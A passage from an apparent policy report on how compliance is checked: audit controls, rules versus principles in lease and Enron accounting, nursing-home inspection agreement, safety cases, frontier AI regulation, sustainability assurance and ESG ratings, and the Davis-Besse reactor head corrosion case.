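Section 404 audits are possible largely because the controls protect financial statements, which auditors can already judge against GAAP. These statements contain a limited set of claims: that assets exist and sales occurred, that nothing is missing, that the values are right, that the company owns what it lists, and that the presentation is proper. For each important account, the auditor asks what could make one of these claims false under GAAP and looks for a control that would prevent or catch the error.

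The accounts also provide a common unit. An auditor can compare a weakness in shipping records with one in the stockroom because both could cause errors measured in dollars, and can consider whether the two together would be material. An overstatement usually can't exceed the amount the company recorded.

Finally, the accounts provide a second way to check whether the controls worked. The auditor who tests the controls also tests the balances directly, and a restatement may reveal years later an error that the controls missed. Rice and Weber could identify unreported weaknesses only because restatements had exposed them.

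Other controls lack some or all of these advantages, which matters for Illinois's requirement to assess AI developers' internal controls. Suppose a developer allows only 12 named employees to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. An auditor could test the design of that control and check the access logs, much as with the shipping receipts. But if the logs showed three copies by other people, the auditor would have no recorded balance to limit the possible loss and no agreed figure for when the loss became material. A theft might also go undetected. Somebody would have to define a material failure before the auditor could judge severity, whereas accountants had been writing rules about errors in accounts for more than sixty years before section 404.

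## Detailed rules, broad principles and reviewers' agreement

The people who wrote the codes described so far had to decide how much to specify and how much to leave to the judgment of those applying them. The boiler committee specified nearly everything about the thickness of a cylinder, while the PCAOB left auditors to judge how serious a control weakness is. More detail often makes checking more consistent. But companies can arrange their affairs to get around a detailed rule, and inspectors with hundreds of rules to check may agree less than inspectors with a few.

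A rules-based requirement specifies an action or a cut-off. For example, a factory owner must test the sprinkler pump every 92 days, and it must deliver at least 2,000 litres a minute. A principles-based requirement sets a broad standard of conduct, such as maintaining the pump with due care. A goal-based requirement names a result, such as sprinklers that can contain a fire until the fire brigade arrives, and leaves the method to the owner. Pure examples are rare, because regulators tend to add guidance to goals and exceptions to rules. Legal scholars call broad principles and goals "standards", as opposed to rules, although accountants and engineers also use that word for their most detailed codes.

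### Three parts of precision

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it without much effort. It is congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wanted. He illustrates these qualities with three ways of deciding when airline pilots must retire.

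| Wording | Transparency | Accessibility | Fit with purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday | High | High | Poor: it grounds safe older pilots and may let unsafe younger ones fly |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Low | Uncertain: the sentence is short, but applying it may mean weighing many factors | Good, if readers understand "unreasonable" as the rulemaker did |
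| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables | High | Low | Possibly good |

Improving a rule in one respect tends to make it worse in another. The rulemaker could exempt "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, but that phrase would be vague. The exemption could instead require pilots to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, but that test would have little to do with flying.

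Diver also suggests how to measure the three qualities. A researcher would ask a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The time they took would indicate the rule's accessibility, their agreement with one another its transparency, and their agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers its fit. When accountants call criteria reliable, they mean that people applying them agree with one another. People can agree perfectly on how to apply a rule that fits terribly, such as a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which is easy to apply consistently but has nothing to do with the ability to fly.

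The best mixture depends on costs. Diver expects transparent rules where an agency has a large caseload or violations are easy to hide, and more flexible or intricate rules where a wrong decision is expensive. He also expects vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting acts, because licensing officials must predict how a complex activity will turn out.

### Settling the content before or after

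*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Kaplow calls a law a rule if its content is decided before people act, and a standard if a court or agency decides it afterwards, when ruling on a case. The age limit and the medical tables are both rules, although one is a single line and the other might fill a book. A court applying the "unreasonable risk" wording after a crash might consider only the pilot's age or everything in the tables.

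Rules usually cost more to write than standards, but standards cost more for everyone who later has to interpret them, so the choice depends heavily on how often the question will arise. Suppose a regulator would have to spend $200,000 to establish what flow a sprinkler pump needs, and each factory owner would otherwise spend $2,000 on advice on the same question. If reading the finished rule costs almost nothing, writing it saves money once more than 100 factories need the answer. If only five need it, the regulator would do better to settle disputes as they arise. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

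Waiting causes a particular problem for an auditor, who then has to supply the missing content while judging the client.

### A lease at 89 per cent and a lease at 90

A bright-line rule has a fixed cut-off that leaves no room for judgment about which side a case falls on. American lease accounting had one of the best-known examples. Leasing a machine for most of its useful life is close to buying it with borrowed money. The FASB's Statement 13, issued in 1976, required companies to capitalise such leases, which means recording both an asset and a debt. For other leases, they recorded only the rent.

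The statement contained four tests, and meeting any one of them made the lease a capital lease. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?* describes one of them as the main obstacle for companies that wanted to keep leases off the balance sheet. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?* gives the test as whether the present value of the minimum payments reached 90 per cent of the asset's fair value, after an adjustment for certain tax credits. Present value is what future payments are worth today, allowing for interest. For equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

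**PV = A × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r**

A is the yearly payment, r the interest rate and n the number of years. Suppose two companies each lease a $1 million machine for five years at an interest rate of 8 per cent. Each machine should last eight years, and neither lease meets any of the other tests.

| | Lease at 89 per cent | Lease at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $222,906 | $225,411 |
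| Present value | $890,000 | $900,000 |
| Classification | Operating lease | Capital lease |
| Debt recorded at the start | None | $900,000 |
| Expense in the first year | $222,906 | $252,000 |

The payments differ by about $2,500 a year, but a lender would see $900,000 of debt on one balance sheet and none on the other.

Two auditors with the same inputs would classify both leases identically, so the test was highly transparent. But the result still depended on a judgment about the interest rate. At 8.5 per cent, the payments in the right-hand column have a present value of about $888,000, which puts that lease below the threshold too.

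Companies designed leases to fall just short of the cut-off. The SEC's *Staff Report on Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements, Special Purpose Entities and Related Issues* (2005) found that leases were clustering at terms close to the bright lines without crossing them, and recommended that the FASB reconsider its lease rules.

The FASB replaced the standard in February 2016. Under the new one, a company records an asset and a liability for most leases, according to BDO's *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842*. Public companies had to apply it to financial years beginning after 15 December 2018. The two leases in the example would now appear as liabilities of $890,000 and $900,000, which accurately reflects how little they differ.

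Lease accounting still has cut-offs. Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet* explains that a company may leave a lease off its balance sheet if it runs for 12 months or less and contains no purchase option, though companies gain less from this because short leases usually involve smaller sums. American rules also still divide leases into two classes, which determine how the expense is spread over the years, whereas the international standard has only one class for lessees. The new American criteria for classifying leases are less numerical, but Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840* notes that the FASB lets companies keep using the old bright lines to apply them.

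### Enron's 3 per cent

Another accounting cut-off, the 3 per cent rule for special-purpose entities, became notorious when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. A special-purpose entity is a separate business that a company sets up for a narrow task, such as owning certain assets and borrowing against them. By convention, the company could leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets, and if that money was truly at risk.

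In 1997 Enron used an entity called Chewco to buy out its partner in an investment venture for $383 million. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that about $11.5 million of this, almost exactly 3 per cent, was supposed to be outside equity. But the bank that had lent most of that stake demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and the cash came from the venture. More than half of the supposed outside equity was therefore not at risk. In November 2001 Enron restated its accounts back to 1997 to include Chewco and the venture, which added hundreds of millions of dollars of debt in each year.

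Chewco broke the 3 per cent convention, as investigators could easily calculate once they knew about the cash. The convention also had a flaw that better checking could not have fixed. If the $11.5 million had been real, Enron could have guaranteed much of the remaining borrowing and still kept all of it off its balance sheet. An auditor could have confirmed that Chewco met the test, even though the test did not adequately show who bore the risk.

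After the collapse, the FASB adopted a replacement that required a closer look at who would bear an entity's losses. It was less mechanical but still open to the same tactics. *SEC Takes Aim at Lease Accounting*, a discussion on a project finance law website, describes it as having proved too easy to structure around.

### Objectives-oriented standards

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress ordered a study of whether American accounting should rely more on principles. The SEC's staff published it in July 2003 and rejected relying on either detailed rules or principles alone. They argued that "financial engineers" could use rules full of cut-offs and exceptions to work out how to avoid the purpose of a standard. Detailed rules also led to more detailed guidance, and by then there were more than 800 pages of it on accounting for derivatives. Accountants still had to use judgment to decide which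 of several conflicting exceptions applied.

The study gave company mergers as one example. Under 12 criteria that the FASB had since abolished, a company that acquired 90 per cent of another through an exchange of shares might be able to combine the two sets of accounts at their old book values, but one that acquired 89 per cent could not. In the staff's illustration, a target with $300 of yearly income would add either $300 or $200 to the buyer's profit, depending on the accounting method, even though the cash flows were identical.

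The staff were just as critical of "principles-only" standards, which give a broad aim and little help in applying it. Before 1995, for instance, companies had to record a loss when a long-lived asset's value was impaired, but had no guidance on when that had happened. Companies in similar positions could then report different results, and regulators would have trouble proving that any of them was wrong.

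The staff's preferred "objectives-oriented" standard would state its purpose, give enough detail for consistent use, contain few exceptions and avoid percentage tests. The staff predicted that accountants might need less judgment under such a standard than under either extreme, but acknowledged that nobody could test the system directly before adopting it. The FASB agreed with the recommendations in 2004, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004).

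Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked auditors at one large firm to describe clients' attempts to manage their earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a desired figure. Managers were more likely to do this by structuring transactions when standards were precise, as with the 89 per cent lease, and through their judgments, such as choosing a convenient estimate, when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the method matched the standard in this way. The study relies on attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, but it suggests that removing cut-offs changes how managers try to manage earnings more than whether they try.

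Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) reached a more favourable result for principles. In their experiments, experienced preparers of accounts decided how to classify a lease, and those with a less precise standard were less likely to choose the classification that made the accounts look better. Part of the explanation seems to be that they worried more about a regulator challenging their judgment later. A company can defend itself by citing a numerical test it has met, but when it applies a principle it has to defend its reasoning. If so, the benefit depends on having a regulator that preparers believe might challenge them.

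### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

These accounting studies concern the people who must comply with standards, but the most striking evidence about the people who check compliance comes from nursing homes. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared inspections in Australia, which had adopted 31 broad standards in 1987, with those in the United States, which had more than 500 federal rules by 1986. One Australian standard called for a homelike environment and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. The researchers and the American regulators they spoke to had expected such wording to be hopeless for inspection.

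The study tested inter-rater agreement, or how often independent reviewers reach the same finding on the same case. An experienced nurse inspected each home in a sample of 50 in Australia during the official team's visit, without discussing the standards with the team. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. Their ratings for homelike environment matched in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after they compared notes. The American figures came from earlier studies.

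| Homes | Inspections compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in Australia | Official team and independent nurse, same visit | Reliability of 0.93 for total scores, where 1 is perfect |
| 20 in Wisconsin | State and federal teams, about 30 days apart | Both teams cited 8 per cent of 437 deficiencies |
| 13 in New York and Massachusetts | Two teams at the same time | Both teams cited 58 per cent of deficiencies |
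| 21 in Tennessee | Two state teams, a day apart | The second team cited 25 per cent of the regulations that the first had cited |

These percentages are not directly comparable. If two American teams each cite 20 of 500 rules and have five citations in common, the second team has repeated only 25 per cent of the first team's citations. But the teams disagree about only 30 of the 500 rules, so by the method used for the individual Australian standards they agree 94 per cent of the time. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because homes often failed the Australian standards, with 12 of the 31 met in fewer than half of cases, and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

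The researchers' observations of 103 inspections in the two countries make their finding more convincing. American inspectors could not keep hundreds of rules in mind, so they forgot some and returned to a few favourites. At the end of a visit, a team typically agreed on what was wrong, searched for rule numbers to cite it under, and marked everything else as met without discussion. One problem might produce one citation or three, depending on how hard the team looked. The Australian teams could go through all 31 standards, list the good and bad points on each, and go back for missing evidence. They also had to explain every rating to the home's managers, 93 per cent of whom had attended a course on the standards.

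Detailed protocols were also easy to exploit. Where inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their samples were small, and they suspected that inspectors in different Australian states would have agreed less. They also acknowledge a more serious problem, that agreement may have been high partly because the inspections were shallow, since inspectors agree when they all overlook the same problem. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. The Australian visits consistently missed such errors.

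The comparison also cannot separate the effect of broader requirements from the effect of having fewer of them. An earlier Wisconsin project had achieved a reliability of 0.78 with 11 criteria, which suggests that a short list matters at least as much as broad wording. An inspector measuring the wall of one boiler does not face the same overload, but the NRC found a similar problem when the volume of its technical specifications was distracting attention from the important ones.

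### Arguing that a plant is safe

The Australian inspectors judged results without a detailed code, but a visitor can see within a day whether residents have any privacy. The chance of a major accident is much harder to observe. British regulators of nuclear sites and offshore platforms deal with this by requiring a safety case, in which the operator identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards, and argues from evidence that they are enough. Expert inspectors then judge the argument. Parliament extended the system to offshore installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. An operator may not run one of these installations until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

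The operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that goes back to a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine. Suppose a new valve would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, over a platform's remaining 20 years. The expected saving is 10 × 0.00005 × 20, or 0.01 lives. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. The operator could probably refuse a valve that costs £1 million but would have to fit one that costs £15,000. At £80,000, competent inspectors might disagree, because the courts have not set the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. They might also dispute the accident frequencies, which would change the answer more.

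Safety cases have an important advantage over detailed codes because they directly address whether a design is safe enough. An operator questioned about an unusual design cannot reply that no rule covers it. The regulator also does not have to foresee every design, which suits industries with only a few plants, each different from the others. Diver's expectation of looser licensing criteria fits this system well.

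The British system also has definite criteria. Inspectors expect operators to follow established good practice, including engineering codes, unless the operators can justify an alternative that is at least as safe. A nuclear operator must also derive operating limits from its safety case, and an inspector can check those limits much as an American inspector checks technical specifications.

This alternative to codification makes heavy demands on the regulator. Its inspectors must understand the plant well enough to challenge engineers who work on it every day and to spot a hazard missing from a long, confidently written safety case. They need access to the site, the staff and the data behind the calculations, because an operator naturally selects evidence that supports its own case. They also need the power to refuse permission or stop work; otherwise the operator can wait out their objections.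 Outsiders still depend on the inspectors' judgment. An accountant hired by an investor could confirm that the regulator had accepted the safety case but could not repeat the assessment.

### Principles first for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules* (July 2024), Schuett and colleagues applied the debate about rules and principles to the most capable AI models. They asked how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it, and worked through nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and monitoring for misuse. They recommended that governments begin with high-level principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They thought requirements would probably become more rule-based as knowledge improved.

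The case for this order rested on the assumptions that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices were immature, and that developers were best placed to improve them. A detailed rule written under those conditions could soon become obsolete or direct effort towards a test that measures the wrong thing. But the opening stage, much like a safety case, needs a regulator with expert staff, access and the power to object. Without one, developers would interpret the principles for themselves.

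Kaplow's argument about frequency also favours waiting, since only a handful of companies build such models and a rule would therefore spare only those few the cost of working out their duties. The argument is less persuasive where the harm could be catastrophic, because a court that decides after an accident what a vague duty required is too late to help the people the duty was meant to protect.

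## Sustainability assurance before its criteria were settled

Companies sometimes buy assurance before anyone has agreed on the criteria for judging their conduct, as happened with sustainability reporting. A company's report on its environmental, social and governance (ESG) record may cover anything from greenhouse gas emissions to bribery and child labour among its suppliers. Practitioners gave assurance on these reports while several reporting standards competed and many were voluntary, so companies had wide discretion over what to report and how to measure it.

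### What practitioners agreed to check

IRBA's *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, explains how to apply ISAE 3000 to sustainability reports. *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* (2018), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), does the same for the institute's attestation standards. Both sets of standards apply to almost any subject, so neither has rules for counting workplace injuries or litres of recycled water.

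The company had to supply that detail, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. IRBA distinguishes two kinds of criteria a company selects or develops. Scoping criteria determine which indicators the company reports and which of those the practitioner checks. Measurement criteria determine how the company calculates each indicator.

Most engagements covered only selected indicators. A legitimate reason for this was that judging whether an entire sustainability report is complete can be highly subjective. But AICPA warns that a company may pick the indicators that will come out well, and that readers may think the practitioner's conclusion covers the rest of the report. A mining company could obtain assurance on its office recycling but not on deaths underground. If a company narrows the work to avoid reporting something that readers need, the practitioner may have to refuse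 the engagement.

The guides also exclude some claims. A practitioner can't check "we are an ethical company" unless the company spells out a consistent way to evaluate it. A claim to have the best water performance in the industry also fails, because it's unclear which aspect of water use it refers to. Other claims are easy to check but not very informative. A company could follow its own grievance policy for every complaint and still have unhappy employees, and IRBA considers compliance with such a policy unlikely to be a relevant measure of employee wellbeing.

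### One supplier figure, six answers

Suppose a clothing company wants to report what share of its suppliers is sustainable. It buys €200 million of goods a year from 400 direct suppliers, and it can identify another 1,200 businesses that supply them.

| What makes a supplier "sustainable" | Which suppliers count | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It signed the company's code of conduct | All direct suppliers | 340 of 400 | 85% |
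| It reported no serious violations in a questionnaire | Direct suppliers that replied | 220 of 275 | 80% |
| It reported no serious violations in a questionnaire | All direct suppliers, with no reply treated as a failure | 220 of 400 | 55% |
| It passed an independent inspection in the past two years | All direct suppliers, weighted by spending | €90m of €200m | 45% |
| It passed an independent inspection in the past two years | All direct suppliers, each counted once | 60 of 400 | 15% |
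| It passed an independent inspection in the past two years | Direct suppliers and the businesses that supply them | 100 of 1,600 | 6% |

A practitioner could confirm any of these figures from the company's records. For the same 400 suppliers, the choice of definition alone moves the answer from 85 to 15 per cent. The gap between 80 and 55 per cent depends entirely on how the company counts the 125 suppliers that never answered the questionnaire, about which it knows nothing. AICPA also separates the operations a company controls from the wider activities its business affects, and lets the company choose how much of the second group to report on. Suppliers all fall in the second group, so the company can report on only these 400 or include more.

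By IRBA's reasoning about the grievance policy, the number of suppliers that have signed a code of conduct is probably not a relevant measure of sustainability. The number would be acceptable if the company labelled it "suppliers that have signed our code". A practitioner who insists on that label helps readers even before testing any evidence.

The practitioner should also compare the company's method with last year's. If the company switched from counting inspected suppliers to weighting them by spending, the share it reports as inspected would rise from 15 to 45 per cent with no change at any factory.

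### What limited assurance can improve

A company can ask for reasonable assurance on some indicators and limited assurance on others in the same report. Limited assurance on the 85 per cent figure could reveal that the company had counted some suppliers twice, or that the share had jumped since the previous year for no apparent reason, but it would be much less likely to uncover a forged signature.

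Many sustainability figures, such as the methane released by burning fuel, are estimates. AICPA points out that a practitioner generally cannot reduce the uncertainty in these estimates by doing more checks, whether in a review or an examination. The company would need a better measuring method. The practitioner can still assess whether the company has explained its method and the likely range of error well enough for readers to compare its figures with those of other companies.

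Assurance may also make reports longer without making them better. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which cut back European reporting duties, records companies' concerns about assurance providers' work. It aims to reduce the risk that providers inadvertently encourage companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much effort deciding what is material.

These points are based on how practitioners do the work and on complaints about it, so they don't show how many errors limited assurance catches. Comparing companies that buy assurance with those that don't would give only a rough answer, because companies that volunteer for it may already keep better records.

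### Six raters and 924 companies

ESG ratings, which score companies for investors, show how much assessments can differ when the concept being assessed is undefined. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, using 2014 data. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A company could be in the top tenth for one agency and below average for another.

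To explain the disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and separated three causes.

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The agencies measure the same attribute differently, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes an attribute, such as lobbying, that another leaves out | 38% |
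| Weight | The agencies attach different importance to the same attribute | 6% |

The exact split depends on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight still mattered little. The researchers also had to decide which indicators belonged together, because the agencies rarely measured anything the same way. All six covered supply chains, for example, but one used 21 indicators and two used only three.

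Some of the disagreement concerned plain facts. Whether a company has separate people as chief executive and chair is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between agencies' scores on that point was only 0.59. An agency that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, and this halo effect accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. Possible causes are that analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, and that some agencies won't give a good score where a company has left a question unanswered, whatever its performance. The clothing company also had to decide how to treat the 125 suppliers that did not respond.

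The two agencies with a common owner were an exception. They probably used very similar data, and measurement explained only 17 per cent of their disagreement, while scope explained 81 per cent. Sharing data seems to remove much of the disagreement about measurement, but agencies can still disagree about what the ratings should cover.

Credit ratings agree far more closely. Berg and colleagues put their correlation at 99 per cent, although this was an illustrative calculation from data published in 1998. They explain the contrast by noting that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, and that financial reporting standards have had a century to mature.

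The study covers rating agencies rather than assurance practitioners, so it doesn't measure the quality of assurance. An agency chooses its own questions and forms its own opinion of a company, whereas a practitioner works from stated criteria. Two practitioners could both confirm that 60 of the 400 suppliers had passed an inspection, even if two agencies drew opposite conclusions about the company. The study does show how far experts can disagree when nobody has fixed the definition, and it suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even with a list of approved topics.

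Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose having regulators impose one official rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose but not how raters interpret it. The clothing company would then publish its inspection results in a common format, and readers could decide how much inspections matter.

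### From voluntary guidelines to ISSA 5000

Common reporting criteria developed slowly. The Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit body, published its first guidelines in 2000, for reports on a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people. Companies often combined them with other criteria, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for emissions. The International Sustainability Standards Board, set up by the foundation that oversees international accounting standards, issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on sustainability risks and opportunities in general and one on climate. Both are written for investors, who mainly want to know how these matters could affect the company's finances. The Initiative's and the Board's standards therefore cover partly different information, and a company may have good reason to use both.

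Standards for the assurance itself came later. In November 2024 the IAASB issued ISSA 5000, its first standard for sustainability assurance as a whole. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says it applies to information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, or as at a specific date from then on. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first full year covered is 2027, so most readers will not see the results until 2028. Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance* reports that once ISSA 5000 takes effect, ISAE 3000 will no longer apply to this work in countries that have adopted the IAASB's standards.

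ISSA 5000 is principles-based. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000* (2025) explains that it absorbs an earlier standard on greenhouse gas statements. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* describes it as compatible with any suitable reporting framework and open to practitioners who are not accountants. It does for sustainability roughly what GAAS does for financial audits, so a company still needs reporting criteria equivalent to GAAP, and the clothing company would still have to define a sustainable supplier.

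By September 2026 the IAASB listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted the standard or a local equivalent, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and South Africa. Australia applied its version to periods from January 2025. Some others allowed more time or covered only voluntary assurance.

### Europe and the United States in late 2026

The European Union made limited assurance compulsory before it had its own standard for the work. The Commission adopted the first European Sustainability Reporting Standards, the criteria for the reports, in July 2023. The first large companies reported under the new rules in 2025, using their 2024 data. The Commission was due to adopt limited assurance standards by October 2026, but the February 2026 directive postponed that to 1 July 2027. According to the directive, the lack of harmonised assurance standards was contributing to companies' problems. Several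 countries, including France and Spain, are waiting for the Commission's standard, which will build on ISSA 5000, before deciding what to adopt.

The directive also limited compulsory reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average. Accountancy Europe (2026) confirms that limited assurance remains mandatory for those companies. The European Union dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance to avoid raising companies' costs. The Commission had been due to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if a study found it feasible.

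The reporting criteria are changing too. The directive took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The directive committed the Commission to revising the reporting standards within six months of that date by removing the least important items, clarifying unclear provisions and preferring numbers to narrative where possible. Those changes should make reports easier to check. But supplier data may become harder to get, because businesses with up to 1,000 employees gained the right to refuse requests that go beyond a voluntary standard. The clothing company may then use estimates for the suppliers that decline.

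The United States has no comparable federal regime. The SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, suspended them the following month because of lawsuits, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending them. California's 2023 emissions law, as enacted, requires large companies doing business in the state to obtain limited assurance from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. The PCAOB does not adopt the IAASB's standards. Practitioners who report on sustainability, for both public and private companies, use the AICPA's attestation standards, which its standards board is working to align with ISSA 5000.

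### Useful practice or borrowed credibility

One can see early assurance as the way a profession learns. By 2018 practitioners had learned to question a company's definitions, boundaries and choice of indicators, six years before the IAASB issued a standard for this work. American auditors had likewise certified that accounts followed accepted principles before anyone had listed those principles in full. It is less clear that selling assurance led companies towards common measures. The first ESG rating agency opened in 1983, and three decades of investor demand had not brought the agencies into agreement. Companies in Europe got common criteria because legislators required them.

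On a less favourable view, assurance lends credibility to claims that nobody can check. The rules already require practitioners to refuse the most obvious cases, such as "we are an ethical company". A greater danger is a figure that is correct but means less than it seems to, such as the statement that 85 per cent of a company's suppliers are sustainable. Publishing the figure on a web page adds to the danger, because the company can change the text around it without telling the practitioner.

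Before there were common criteria, most of the benefit probably went to later practitioners and standard-setters, while readers at the time bore the risk of misunderstanding. A company could have reduced that risk with little effort by printing the definition next to the number and keeping it the same from year to year. Investors who read only that 85 per cent of direct suppliers are sustainable, with independent assurance, cannot know that the company chose among six answers. If they read instead that 15 per cent passed an independent inspection in the past two years, they can decide whether that is the right measure.

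## When organisations comply and are still unsafe

The clothing company's figure of 85 per cent was correct, but investors learned little about its suppliers from it. In safety work, a correct figure can also hide the fact that a plant is close to failure. This can happen in four ways, each of which could affect the factory owner's sprinkler pump.

| What goes wrong | At the factory |
|---|---|
| The criterion measures the wrong thing | The test runs on mains power, which a fire would probably cut |
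| The limit is too loose | The pump must deliver 2,000 litres a minute, but the sprinklers need 3,000 |
| The company arranges its conduct to satisfy the text | The owner rents a better pump for the week of the test |
| The paperwork is detached from the work | The log records a full test, but the technician only switched the pump on |

An owner whose log is false hasn't complied, but a reviewer who reads only the log will think they have. Real cases often combine several of these faults.

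### The leak at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. In 2002 the lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Nozzles for the control rods pass through the head. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves behind boric acid, which under some conditions quickly eats into carbon steel.

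The plant's technical specifications limited leakage from unidentified sources to 1 gallon a minute, or 1,440 gallons a day, and allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, meaning the metal of the vessel, pipes and nozzles. The crew could measure unidentified leakage but could not tell from the measurement where the water was coming from. The monthly averages below come from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002).

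| Period | Unidentified leakage (gallons a minute) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal level before late 1998 | Less than 0.1 | 1.0 |
| October 1998 to May 1999, during a temporary change to relief valve piping | Up to 0.8 | 1.0 |
| May 1999 to February 2002 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.0 |

The plant shut down in February 2002, and inspectors found cracks in several nozzles. When workers withdrew the machine they were using to repair one of them, the nozzle tipped over, although more than six inches of surrounding steel should have held it in place. On 5 March the company discovered that acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the full thickness of the steel. That left only the lining, which was not designed for the purpose, to hold back water at more than 2,000 psi. An early NRC notice put the remaining metal at about 3/8 of an inch, while Nuclear Engineering International reported a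 quarter of an inch (6.35 millimetres). If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

Tests in the early 1990s had suggested that boric acid solutions could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year. At that rate, the acid would corrode through the head in about 20 months, less than the plant's two-year operating cycle. According to the NRC task force, this could happen at leak rates far below 1 gallon a minute, too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. The limit was therefore much too loose to protect the head. Total leakage was also the wrong measure, because a small leak through a cracked nozzle was far more dangerous than a larger one from a valve.

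There were plenty of other signs of a leak. Boric acid coated the coils of the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors, which were part of the leak detection system, had needed changing once a month, but from late 1998 they sometimes needed it daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust on the filters, in particles so fine that they had probably come from a very small steam leak. In response, the company installed air filters in the building, moved the monitors' sampling points and obtained the NRC's permission to run with fewer working leak detectors. It treated the clogged monitors as the problem, though the clogging may have been a sign of the leak.

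The NRC's own regional staff later told the task force that they had not seen the symptoms as a potentially significant safety issue, partly because the leak rate was within the specification. From April 2000 the agency also used a performance indicator that would have prompted extra inspection at half the limit, but leakage never reached that level while the indicator was in use.

### What the operator did break

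The Davis-Besse plant did not comply with its own specification, which allowed "No PRESSURE BOUNDARY LEAKAGE". The specification is quoted in the *Reply to Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* from FENOC, the plant's operating company. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), FENOC broke that rule from at least 18 May 2000, when it restarted the plant after refuelling, until the shutdown on 16 February 2002.

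The NRC listed nine violations in its notice. It accused the company of wilfully failing to clean and inspect the whole head, which the company's own corrosion procedure required, and of wilfully giving the regulator incomplete and inaccurate information. The proposed penalties came to $5.45 million, including $5 million for operating with the leak. The NRC called it the largest single fine it had ever proposed, although the legal maximum for the leak alone was about $75 million.

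The records were also a poor guide to the work. During the 2000 refuelling, staff washed the head with hot water and closed the work order with a note that the work was "performed without deviations". The company's newsletter reported a successful cleaning, and an internal quality audit concluded that the deposits were gone. But a videotape reviewed by the NRC task force showed thick deposits still covering the centre of the head. On the tape of the earlier inspection, the camera operators had talked of "mountains" of boron. The corrosion procedure included an inspection checklist, but some engineers thought it had little or no value and typically left it incomplete.

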